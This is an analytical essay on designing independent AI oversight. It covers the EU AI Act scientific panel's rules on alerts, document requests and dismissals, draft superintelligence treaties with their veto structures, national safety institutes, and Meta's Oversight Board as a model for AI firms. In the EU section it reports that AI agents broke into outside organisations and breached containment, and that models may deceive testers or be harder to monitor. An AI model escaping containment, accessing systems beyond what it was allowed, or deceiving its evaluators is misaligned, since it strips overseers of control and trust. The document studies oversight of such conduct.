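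Experts may have past ties to AI companies if they declare them. The European Commission's form asks about jobs, consultancies, research funding and advisory posts in the previous five years, as well as patents, public testimony and the interests of close family. The form also asks about shareholdings in any one company that are worth more than €10,000 or carry at least 5 percent of the votes. Officials review the answers and may reject candidates or exclude them from certain meetings, drafts or votes. The Commission publishes the declarations of the experts it appoints, and critics have asked the UN panel to do the same.

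The experts serve in a personal capacity. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an online guide to the panel. On paper, this rule protects them from the Commission as well as from companies and governments, whereas the UN's oath forbids only instructions from outside the UN.

### Pay for assigned tasks only

The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, and only if they serve as rapporteur or contributor. For other work, they can claim travel costs and sometimes living expenses. A task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors. If the office requested five tasks at once and no expert worked on more than one, the Commission would pay 15 of the 60 experts.

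This keeps the panel cheap and rewards the people who do the work, but it also gives members more reason to do what the office asks than to look for risks the office has overlooked. The European Commission's regulation lets members start preparing a qualified alert on their own initiative at any time, but it provides no fee for this work. An expert with a full-time job could spend several unpaid weekends gathering evidence of a danger, while a colleague earned a fee for designing a test the office wanted.

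### What the chair may do

The panel's members recommend a chair and vice-chair by a majority of the whole panel, and the Commission appoints them. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Under the European Commission's regulation, both serve two years and can serve one more term. The regulation does not specify whether the Commission may appoint someone the members did not recommend. If a chair leaves early, the panel and the Commission choose a replacement in the same way, but there are no separate grounds for removing a chair.

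The chair can decide almost nothing alone. The Commission must consult him when it chooses who will handle a task, and experts must answer his messages. If at least three members request a hearing with companies or other outsiders, he may ask the secretariat to organise it, but under the call for applications the secretariat must agree. The regulation does not let him issue an alert, request a company's documents or order a temporary measure, and it does not specify who may call a meeting.

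The regulation is inconsistent about who appoints rapporteurs. Under Recital 6, in its introduction, the chair and the secretariat appoint them together. Under Article 7, the Commission appoints them after consulting the chair, while Articles 15 and 19 refer to appointment by the secretariat. Recitals help interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so the chair must be consulted but cannot veto an appointment.

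Panel members can volunteer for a task, but officials outside the panel choose the rapporteur, who writes the first draft. That choice gives the officials power to shape the finding. Whether the Commission or the secretariat makes the choice matters less, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and provides half of the secretariat.

Because the chair has so little power, a company would gain little by pressuring him. The drawback is that no member can act for the panel in an emergency.

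### Rules of procedure and silent votes

Article 8 requires the panel to adopt and publish rules of procedure. The rules must cover voting, including by silence procedure, in which a written proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The secretariat proposes the rules, and adopting them requires both its agreement and the votes of a majority of members.

The panel does not appear to have published any rules by early December 2026, six months after its members took up their posts. The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day to represent companies, civil society and academics, adopted its rules on 16 November and elected its own co-chairs, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

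The missing details could determine whether an alert passes. Suppose three members email a draft alert to their colleagues in August and give them five days to object. If silence counts as consent, the alert could pass even if none of the other 57 members opened the email. If one objection is enough to stop it, a single member could block an alert that the other 59 support.

The European Commission's regulation requires a majority of the members to decide to issue an alert, so the safer reading is that a majority must expressly agree. A silence procedure would suit minor matters such as approving minutes. But the secretariat must consent to the rules, which gives the AI Office a say in how difficult it will be for the panel to send it an alert.

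### Thirty-one votes for an alert

Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel may issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". Developers of models that meet these conditions have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model meets the conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). An alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

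An alert needs the votes of a majority of all 60 members, which is 31, so a tie defeats it. As on the OPCW's Executive Council, an abstention or an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 experts take part, more than three-quarters of them must be in favour. The regulation does not lower the threshold for recusals, so if conflicts of interest keep five members out of a vote, the 31 votes must come from the other 55.

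The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can demand information from the company, evaluate the model or request safety measures. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert.

The office has two weeks to decide, starting from the day it receives a complete alert. At any time before deciding, it may ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel replies. For example, if the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the deadline is 15 March. If the office asks for further evidence on 12 March and the panel supplies it on 22 March, the deadline moves to 5 April. The European Commission's regulation does not limit how often the office may make such requests.

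Recital 163 of the AI Act describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The AI Office does not have to give the panel reasons for closing an alert. It must inform the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, only if it takes measures.

The regulation justifies the high threshold by citing the possible consequences for the company. A warning from 31 experts is also hard to dismiss as one scientist's obsession. But an alert does not restrain anyone, so a false alarm does less damage than wrongly halting a company's work. The EU could therefore let the chair immediately send a provisional alert that would lapse unless 31 members confirmed it within a week.

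### Twenty votes for documents

The panel can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company with the support of one-third of its members, or 20 of 60. The European Commission's regulation sets out the steps:

1. The rapporteur for a task explains why she cannot complete it without the documents and why she is asking for no more than she needs.
2. At least 20 members authorise her to make the request.
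3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
4. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the demand to the company.
5. The rapporteur promises to use the documents only for the stated purpose and describes how she will protect them. The office can still refuse her access if it foresees a security risk.

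The lower threshold makes sense, since members may need a company's documents before they can tell whether its model is dangerous. But only a rapporteur can make the request, and officials appoint the rapporteur. If members are preparing an alert on their own initiative and officials have not appointed a rapporteur for it, the panel cannot use this procedure, even if all 60 experts want to.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the documents, and only for a limited time. If they then propose an alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed must come from colleagues who have not seen the evidence. Those colleagues would have to trust a summary, and confidentiality might limit its contents. The restriction is still well justified, because a file on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and three readers are less likely to leak it than 60.

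The office must report regularly to the AI Board on these requests and its decisions, so member states would learn if the office kept refusing.

### How an expert can lose her seat

Under Articles 4 and 13 of the regulation, the Commission may dismiss an expert who no longer meets the conditions on independence or who breaks the rules on confidentiality, including the professional secrecy that the EU's treaties require. Article 10 also allows the AI Office to dismiss an expert on independence grounds. None of these articles permits dismissal because the Commission dislikes an expert's findings.

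The grounds for dismissal are broad, however. Experts must declare any interest that others could reasonably see as compromising, and update the declaration whenever their circumstances change. A member who forgets to report a new grant may have broken Article 10. The European Commission's call for applications also allows it to dismiss members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively". The regulation, which is the binding text, does not include this ground, so an expert dismissed for that reason would have a good argument against the decision.

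An expert facing dismissal from the panel would have no right under the regulation to a hearing, or to a vote by her colleagues, which a member of the International Narcotics Control Board would have. The secretariat looks for conflicts of interest, the AI Office can dismiss the expert, and the Commission chooses her replacement. She could presumably challenge her dismissal in the EU's courts, but she might win only after being replaced, as José Bustani did in his case against the OPCW.

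In a close vote, one replacement could change the result. Suppose 31 members support an alert and 29 oppose it. If the Commission dismissed one supporter and her replacement voted against, the vote would tie at 30 and the alert would fail. There is no sign that the Commission has dismissed anyone, and doing so during such a dispute would look terrible. The Commission could far more easily decline to renew a critic's term after two years, because it needs no grounds to do so.

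### The case for a shared secretariat

The AI Office has good reasons to work closely with the panel. The European Commission's *Recital 151* describes the panel's purpose as supporting enforcement of the Act, in particular the office's monitoring of general-purpose models. The office needs the help. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* records that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in the year. The panel's 60 outside specialists are a large addition, even if they serve part-time.

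Officials who run the secretariat can tell the experts which problems the office is working on and use the experts' advice quickly. Confidential documents can stay in one secure system. A separate secretariat would need its own budget, and the UN's human rights committees have had problems when such funding ran short. The Commission also answers to the European Parliament and the courts for how it treats companies, while the experts do not, which is a reason to leave the final decision to officials.

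The arrangement works less well when a warning would embarrass the office. Suppose the office has accepted a company's safety documents, and six months later several experts suspect that the model can deceive its testers. An alert would imply that the office had missed something, and the office could influence who became rapporteur, turn down the request for documents and close the alert. It could also delay the alert without openly suppressing it, by asking twice for further evidence and suggesting a cautious rapporteur. By then the company might have released its next model.

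The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provides the secretariat together with the AI Office. The Centre's officials do not enforce the Act, but like the AI Office's staff, they work for the Commission.

The practical arguments support using the office for meetings, secure files and enforcement, but they don't justify letting it judge the experts' conflicts of interest and dismiss experts. The EU could give both tasks to a body outside the Commission and require the panel's consent to any dismissal. The office could also publish its reasons for closing each alert, leaving out trade secrets, so that the European Parliament could see which warnings the office had rejected.

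### The enquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission announced the experts' appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Within months it had a serious case to deal with, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

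On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss of control, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the experts that the first requests had gone to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether those companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

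The meeting took place more than eleven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its models' role and 18 days after the UN panel published its brief. The EU's experts were slower to meet, but they could get answers from the companies by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests, which they did after the meeting. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether it had affected the EU. The companies also had to explain how they had changed their risk assessments and security. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

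This cooperation supports the case for a shared secretariat, since the experts' questions reached the companies within about six weeks. The Commission mentions no rapporteur and no vote by 20 members in its account, so the panel may not have needed the formal procedure. But an informal route works only while the office wants the same answers as the experts. The Commission has not disclosed whether the experts will see the companies' replies.

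The members met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office briefed them on its enforcement and on the advice it wanted, and invited them to propose their own topics for discussion. They began planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The Commission has announced no qualified alert. The panel had little reason to send one about these incidents, because the office was already questioning both companies. It could also have sent an alert without the public knowing, since the Commission's regulation requires the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts.

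In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the Commission to do more than ask questions. They want it to evaluate models and, if necessary, impose fines and remove models from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The panel's experts could help, because the Commission may appoint them to evaluate models on its behalf.

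The law itself may be a bigger obstacle. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act's research exemption excludes such testing. If they are right, the panel's 31 experts could alert the AI Office to an escaped model, but the Office might have no power to follow up.

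## Draft treaties on superintelligence: a technical body under a council's veto

The EU's scientific panel needs 31 votes to send a warning, and officials don't have to act on it. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would let one officer tighten the world's limits on AI training immediately, but either the United States or China could later end the change on its own.

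Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can build it safely. They think this could take decades and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

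The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, because they could make small runs dangerous.

### The Executive Council and the Director-General

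Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, but could admit others. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. The Technical Body tracks AI chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to the technical rules.

A Director-General runs the Technical Body. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can order a recall at any time. Article III lists no grounds for a recall and provides no hearing. However, the Council needs consensus for any "proactive" decision, which presumably includes a recall. The United States could therefore not repeat its campaign against José Bustani at the OPCW unless China agreed. Reappointment also takes consensus, so either country could end a Director-General's tenure after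 four years by withholding its consent.

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and any one Council member can veto it.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Suppose that researchers publish an equally large advance on 1 March. A run just under the monitoring limit of 10²² operations could now produce a much more capable model without anyone checking it. To restore the old level of protection, the Director-General would have to lower the limit to

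10²² ÷ 7.2 ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

The new limit could take effect on the same day. It would lapse on 31 March if either the United States or China withheld approval, even though the new method would still be available to everyone. Article III has no rule on whether the Director-General could then reissue the change.

It is also unclear whether the 30 days are guaranteed. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, and according to the commentary, even rapid decisions must survive this veto. If a member could use the veto on 2 March, the emergency power would last only as long as both governments tolerated it. A final treaty would need to settle whether members can use the veto during the 30 days.

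### When a veto favours caution

A single veto makes some dangerous activities harder to start and others harder to stop. Under Articles III and IV, an objection from either the United States or China would have these effects:

| Step | Effect of one country's objection |
|---|---|
| Starting a monitored training run | The run does not begin. |
| Keeping an emergency limit after 30 days | The limit lapses. |
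| Pausing a run that looks dangerous | The run may continue. |
| Approving a challenge inspection | The inspection does not take place. |
| Recalling the Director-General | The Director-General stays. |

The rule for starting a training run is cautious, since American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Once the run has begun, the Technical Body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour, but the government whose company is training the model could veto that order. A safer rule would keep the pause in force until several members agreed to lift it.

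Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, under which an inspection proceeds unless a large majority votes within 12 hours to stop it. Under Article III of their draft, however, an accused country with a seat on the Council could block an inspection by itself. Other countries could still use their own intelligence services, impose sanctions or disrupt a dangerous project, but these responses would be slower or riskier than sending inspectors.

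### The reasons for the veto

Scher and colleagues defend the veto by arguing that a treaty without either the United States or China would fail because the two countries lead in AI, and that neither is likely to join if other countries can outvote it on its own security. They add that the rules are easier to change when fewer governments must agree. The Technical Body would do only the work that has to be centralised, such as maintaining the limits on training, while the two powers would use their own inspectors and intelligence to check each other's compliance.

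Scher and colleagues draw their comparisons mostly from nuclear arms control. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and negotiates the details of these safeguards with each country separately. They expect an AI treaty would likewise leave many of its numbers to later documents. They compare their Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and the two powers' parallel checks to American and Soviet missile treaties, which made each side responsible for verification.

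The comparison with the IAEA's Board of Governors does not support a single veto. Another MIRI version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, follows the agency's voting procedures more closely and lets a majority decide most questions. Its council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would take a two-thirds vote. The same 30-day rule applies to emergency changes, but a majority could extend them over American or Chinese objections.

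The 15-member council would protect the Director-General's decisions better, but it might never be created. The two-member Council is easier to imagine, since each power would need to trust only its own judgement. Scher and colleagues also warn that although precedents show such arrangements are feasible, they don't show that they will work. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that it might not survive one superintelligence.

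The two powers would gain further control through the coalition's regular budget, because only Council members would pay for it, on a scale they set themselves. If the United States and China each paid half and one stopped, the Technical Body would lose half its income, twice the share missing at the OPCW in November 2026. Under the 15-member version, all the parties would share the cost on a scale based on the UN's.

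### How often one veto would block a decision

Each new Council member would add another possible veto. If a council has *n* members, and each has an independent probability *q* of objecting to a proposal, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If five members each have a veto and each independently objects to 10 percent of proposals, the council would block 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, of them. It would block 19 percent with two members and 79 percent with 15. If three of the five members had to object to block a proposal, the council would block fewer than 1 percent.

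Real objections are not independent. Allies often oppose the same proposals, and every member may object to a badly drafted rule. Rivals may object to different proposals, since a limit that hurts American companies could help Chinese ones. Even if each member objected to exactly one proposal in ten, the council could block anywhere from 10 percent of proposals, if all five members always objected together, to 50 percent, if no two ever objected to the same one.

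The 10 percent figure is an illustration, and a country's willingness to object would vary with the stakes. China might accept nearly every change to a chip definition and still veto a pause on its most important training run. A member might also block a harmless proposal to win a concession on something else. A Director-General who expected a veto might never make the proposal, so the veto could stop many proposals even if members rarely used it.

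A treaty could keep the veto for permanent changes while making emergency limits harder to cancel. For example, an emergency limit could last until a majority of the Council voted to remove it. On a council of two, a majority means both members, so neither could cancel a limit alone. But if the Director-General restricted AI research mistakenly, one government could keep the limit in place for months because it hurt a rival.

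### The conditional AI safety treaty

National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could take the place of a new technical body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which these institutes would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Companies could continue developing such a model only if the institutes were convinced that it did not pose an unacceptable risk. MIRI's draft would ban the largest training runs regardless of test results, with exceptions for work such as safety research.

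The proposal gives no figure for the threshold and leaves the institutes to set and revise it. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. They could also require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management.

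It is less clear who could stop a company. Scholefield and colleagues' summary says the network of institutes would have "authority to pause development", but in their detailed provisions the institutes judge the risk and the states ensure that development pauses. Suppose the institutes find that a new American model can escape its test environment. They could declare the risk unacceptable, but the American government would have to make the company stop. If it refused, the institutes could not compel it, just as the UN Human Rights Committee could not compel the Philippines, which executed three men despite the Committee's request.

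The proposal also has no voting rule for the institutes, so it is unclear whose finding would count if the British institute considered a model dangerous and the American one considered it safe. Letting any one institute trigger a pause would catch more dangers but cause more false alarms, while requiring unanimity would give every government a veto through its own institute. Tests alone may not settle such a dispute, because they cannot yet certify that a system is safe, as the UK institute has acknowledged.

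### How independent the institutes are

Government institutes do not depend on AI companies for their budgets. But unlike experts who serve in a personal capacity, their staff work for governments and so are not independent of them. Scholefield and colleagues propose no rules on who would appoint an institute's head, protect its budget or dismiss its staff.

An agreement between Britain and Norway shows how closely AI testing is tied to other government aims. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers promised more cooperation on testing between the UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. The statement also promotes commercial computing projects and military uses of AI, and the British ministry coordinating the work is responsible for business and trade. Nothing suggests that ministers have altered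 a test result, but an institute that called for a pause could damage an industry its own ministry was trying to build up.

The pressure on an institute would be greatest where it had the best evidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country. Foreign institutes would then have to rely on its results. For a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the main evidence would come from an agency of the American government. China had no official national institute when they wrote, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

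MIRI's draft requires an inspector from each rival power instead of relying on inspectors to be neutral. American and Chinese inspectors would each have good reason to examine the other country's training runs closely. This could work better than asking civil servants to defy their ministers, but it could also lead each side to refuse harmless runs just to slow the other down.

Institutes could gain some protection from fixed terms for their heads, removal only for cause, and a duty to publish findings by a set date. A team from several countries could test each model so that no single government controlled the evidence. Companies and security services would resist this because the team would see their most sensitive files.

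### The call for a new institution

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. By mid-October, more than 30 countries had signed. The United States and China were missing at the launch, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questioned whether global rules could work without them.

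The call asks companies to have their models tested before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to ensure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

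The proposed institution is much weaker than MIRI's Technical Body. It would bring governments together after a model became dangerous enough, but the call gives it no power to order a halt. The call also does not explain who would appoint the institution's experts, pay them or decide that a model had crossed a threshold. The last question matters most, because a consensus rule would let the country with the dangerous model prevent the meeting, while an independent scientist with the power to decide could make governments meet even when they preferred not to.

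In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's calls for coordination but argued that the urgency required practical solutions. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how far apart the main powers were. At a Security Council meeting two days after the launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". However, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. Such a deal could be one of the confidence-building steps that Scher and colleagues suggest taking before adding stronger controls.

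### One overseer or many

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) supports the call's demands for testing but doubts that the world needs one central institution. He argues that governments first need enough experts of their own to challenge what companies tell them. He would build up many institutes and connect them through common standards, shared incident reports and controlled access to models.

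Komaitis's model is the internet, which no single body runs. One organisation develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and regional registries manage the numbers that identify networks. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up emergency response teams. In 1990 these teams created a forum, FIRST, to share information across borders. Komaitis does not want to copy these bodies exactly, and he accepts that AI's infrastructure is far more concentrated in a few companies than the early internet's was.

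A network has two advantages for independence. A government that silences one institute leaves the others free to publish, and local experts may notice problems that outsiders miss. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, might find failures in a local language that testers in California never examined.

Using many testers also raises the chance of finding a flaw. If each of three institutes has a 40 percent chance of catching it, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. But the common standards that make their results comparable could lead them to run the same tests and miss the same flaw. A good network would therefore share a basic set of tests and leave each institute time to run its own.

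The main objection to relying on a network is that it cannot order a halt. FIRST can work through persuasion because a company that learns of a security hole in its systems usually wants to close it. An AI company that learns of a danger in its new model may lose billions of dollars by stopping, while other people bear much of the risk if it continues. Even if twenty institutes published the same warning, the company could carry on unless a government intervened.

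On 9 November, leaders of nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris that left this problem unsolved. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) records that developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. The signatories also want the existing network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to help make test results comparable. But they gave no one, including the network, the power to order a company to use its shutdown mechanism. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the agreement lacked enforcement power.

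Trade restrictions could give a network some force without a world regulator. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether countries enforce AI safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This could persuade a government to act over months, but it would not stop a training run immediately.

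A central body has the opposite weakness, because its power to stop a run is useless if one government can veto it. The two approaches could be combined. Several institutes could test a model separately, and if, say, three from different countries found an immediate danger, a Director-General could order a 30-day halt. This requirement would limit the Director-General's discretion. The United States and China would still have to agree in advance not to veto the order, which neither has offered to do.

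## Bodies set up by companies: Meta's Oversight Board, OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

A company can set up a review board without waiting for a treaty or a law, and it can give the members access to its files. But the company usually chooses the first members, funds the board and writes its rules. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to limit that influence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays a board of outsiders through a trust. OpenAI lets a committee of directors stop a release, and Anthropic lets a trust elect most of its directors.

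### The trust that pays Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Users can appeal to the board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta must carry out the board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. The charter describes the board's basic structure (Oversight Board, 2023), and the bylaws give the details (Oversight Board, 2025).

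Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back. The trust funds a separate company, which employs the staff and signs contracts with the members. Their pay must not depend on how they rule. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and later another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. It made a further commitment in 2024 of at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would pay enough to keep the board running through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount.

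The trust protects only the money that Meta has already paid. The trustees have to ask for more, and Meta decides on future payments after reading the trust's annual reports. A board that infuriated Meta today could probably keep working until the end of 2028 before running out of money. That is still safer than the OPCW's position in November 2026.

### Who appoints and removes the members

Meta chooses the trustees, three to six individuals and one trust company, and the individual trustees formally appoint the board's members. At the start Meta, then called Facebook, also chose the first four co-chairs and worked with them to pick 16 more members (Facebook, *Welcoming the Oversight Board*, 2020). It expected to share in the selection until the board reached 40 members. The board had only 20 in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026), but its own membership committee now does the recruiting.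 A majority of the board must approve each candidate, and the trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject them. Meta and the public can suggest candidates.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board may serve up to three terms of three years each. A member who wants another term gets it automatically if she has fulfilled her contract. This avoids a weakness of the EU's scientific panel, where the Commission can quietly decline to renew a critic.

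The Oversight Board's trustees may remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for rulings on content. The board can request a removal by a two-thirds vote that excludes the accused member (13 of 19 on a board of 20), but the trustees can also act without a request. The bylaws require the "individual managers" of the funding company to find a breach and the individual trustees to consent, but the same people hold both posts, so the consent adds no independent check. The trustees can also amend most of the code of conduct, so in principle they could tighten a rule and then dismiss someone for breaking it.

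Co-chairs have less protection against removal. The board has three to five co-chairs, chosen under procedures the members adopt. In April 2026, Carozza and San Martín announced in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that the members had selected Khaled Mansour as a co-chair and the trustees had appointed him. The trustees and co-chairs together manage the funding company, and as its managers they can remove a co-chair without a vote of the board. The bylaws list no grounds for removal. With six trustees and four co-chairs, each holding one vote, the six trustees would outnumber the three co-chairs not facing removal. A removed co-chair remains an ordinary member of the board.

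The co-chairs call meetings, set agendas and write internal procedures, deciding by majority vote. The lead co-chair can convene an emergency meeting alone. A remote meeting normally needs two days' notice, or less if the emergency is imminent. The executive director, who heads the staff, answers first to the lead co-chair for carrying out the board's decisions on cases. The EU panel's secretariat, by contrast, works for the Commission.

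### Random panels and urgent cases

An ordinary case goes through these steps:

1. The staff prepare a pool of appeals, using criteria from the case selection committee. This committee has at least three members, and a co-chair leads it.
2. The committee has 90 days to select a case by majority vote. A majority of the full board can overrule it.
3. The staff assign the case at random to five available members, at least one of them from the region that the post most affects. The board does not publish their names.
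4. The five try to agree. If they cannot, three votes decide the case, and nobody may abstain.
5. The whole board sees the draft. A majority, 11 of 20, can send the case to a new panel.
6. The board aims to issue its ruling within 90 days of announcing the case, and Meta then has seven days to comply.

Random assignment removes much of the rapporteur problem, because neither a co-chair nor the staff can choose a sympathetic panel. The selection committee has more influence, since it decides which disputes the board hears.

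The Oversight Board's timetable suits disputes over principle better than emergencies. An appeal can take 90 days to reach a panel, the panel can take another 90 to rule, and Facebook can take seven more to carry out the ruling, for a total of 187 days.

Meta can request an expedited review of an urgent case, and the co-chairs decide whether to accept it. If they do, a panel rules within 30 days without a vote of the full board. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster* reports that a ruling could come in as little as 48 hours. The co-chairs can also speed up a case that the committee has already selected, but only with Meta's consent. Meta decides what happens to the post until the panel rules.

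This delegated procedure lets the co-chairs act quickly, but the company controls when they can use it. An AI review board with the same rule could not open an urgent case against the developer's wishes, and a developer that wanted to release a model within a week would have little reason to ask for one.

### How often Meta complies

The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 rulings, which Meta had to follow, and more than 300 recommendations, which it could refuse, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) by board members Yoshino and Lemos. By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

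The recommendations matter more than the rulings in one respect, because they can change the policy for every user, while a ruling applies only to one post and any identical ones that Meta can find. Meta must answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days. The 75 percent figure shows that Meta often adopts them at least in part, but the count comes from the board itself and combines full and partial adoption, so it doesn't show how often Meta accepted only the easier parts of a proposal.

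Meta also controls some of what the board can see. It can refuse a request for information that it considers unnecessary, technically infeasible or legally sensitive. The board has no authority over private messages or posts on WhatsApp unless Meta extends its remit.

### Who can change the board's rules

Meta cannot abolish most of the board's powers by itself. The charter and bylaws divide the right to amend them:

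| Rules | Who must agree to a change |
|---|---|
| Charter | Meta, most of the individual trustees and most of the board |
| Members, co-chairs and committees | Two-thirds of the board, and the individual trustees |
| How panels handle cases | Two-thirds of the board, the individual trustees and Meta |
| Meta's duties to the board | Meta and the individual trustees, plus two-thirds of the board if it would lose a power |
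| How users appeal | Meta and the individual trustees |
| Code of conduct | The individual trustees, plus Meta for some rules, such as those on conflicts of interest |

But Meta can change the content policies the board applies. In January 2025 it rewrote its policies on fact-checking and moderation without the board's input. A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other groups then urged the board's members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The coalition argued that Meta had abandoned any pretence of oversight.

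The members could still criticise the new policies and recommend changes. They also weigh human rights norms in their rulings. But a board that checks whether a company follows its own rules has much less power when the company can relax them. An AI developer could relax its rules in the same way by raising the level of risk at which its safety policy requires a pause.

### Should AI companies copy the Oversight Board?

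Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should set up similar bodies. They accept that legislation is necessary but consider it too slow to keep up, so they want companies to bind themselves in the meantime. They think the body should have irrevocable funding, and its members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The body should publish its reasons, and the company should have to obey its binding decisions and respond to its recommendations. They also want standards that the company can't alter for convenience, such as international human rights law.

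Their colleagues have made similar arguments. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her time on the board to assess what oversight of advanced AI would need. The Oversight Board followed on 1 October with an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter's main demand is that overseers have diverse members and be independent of the companies they oversee.

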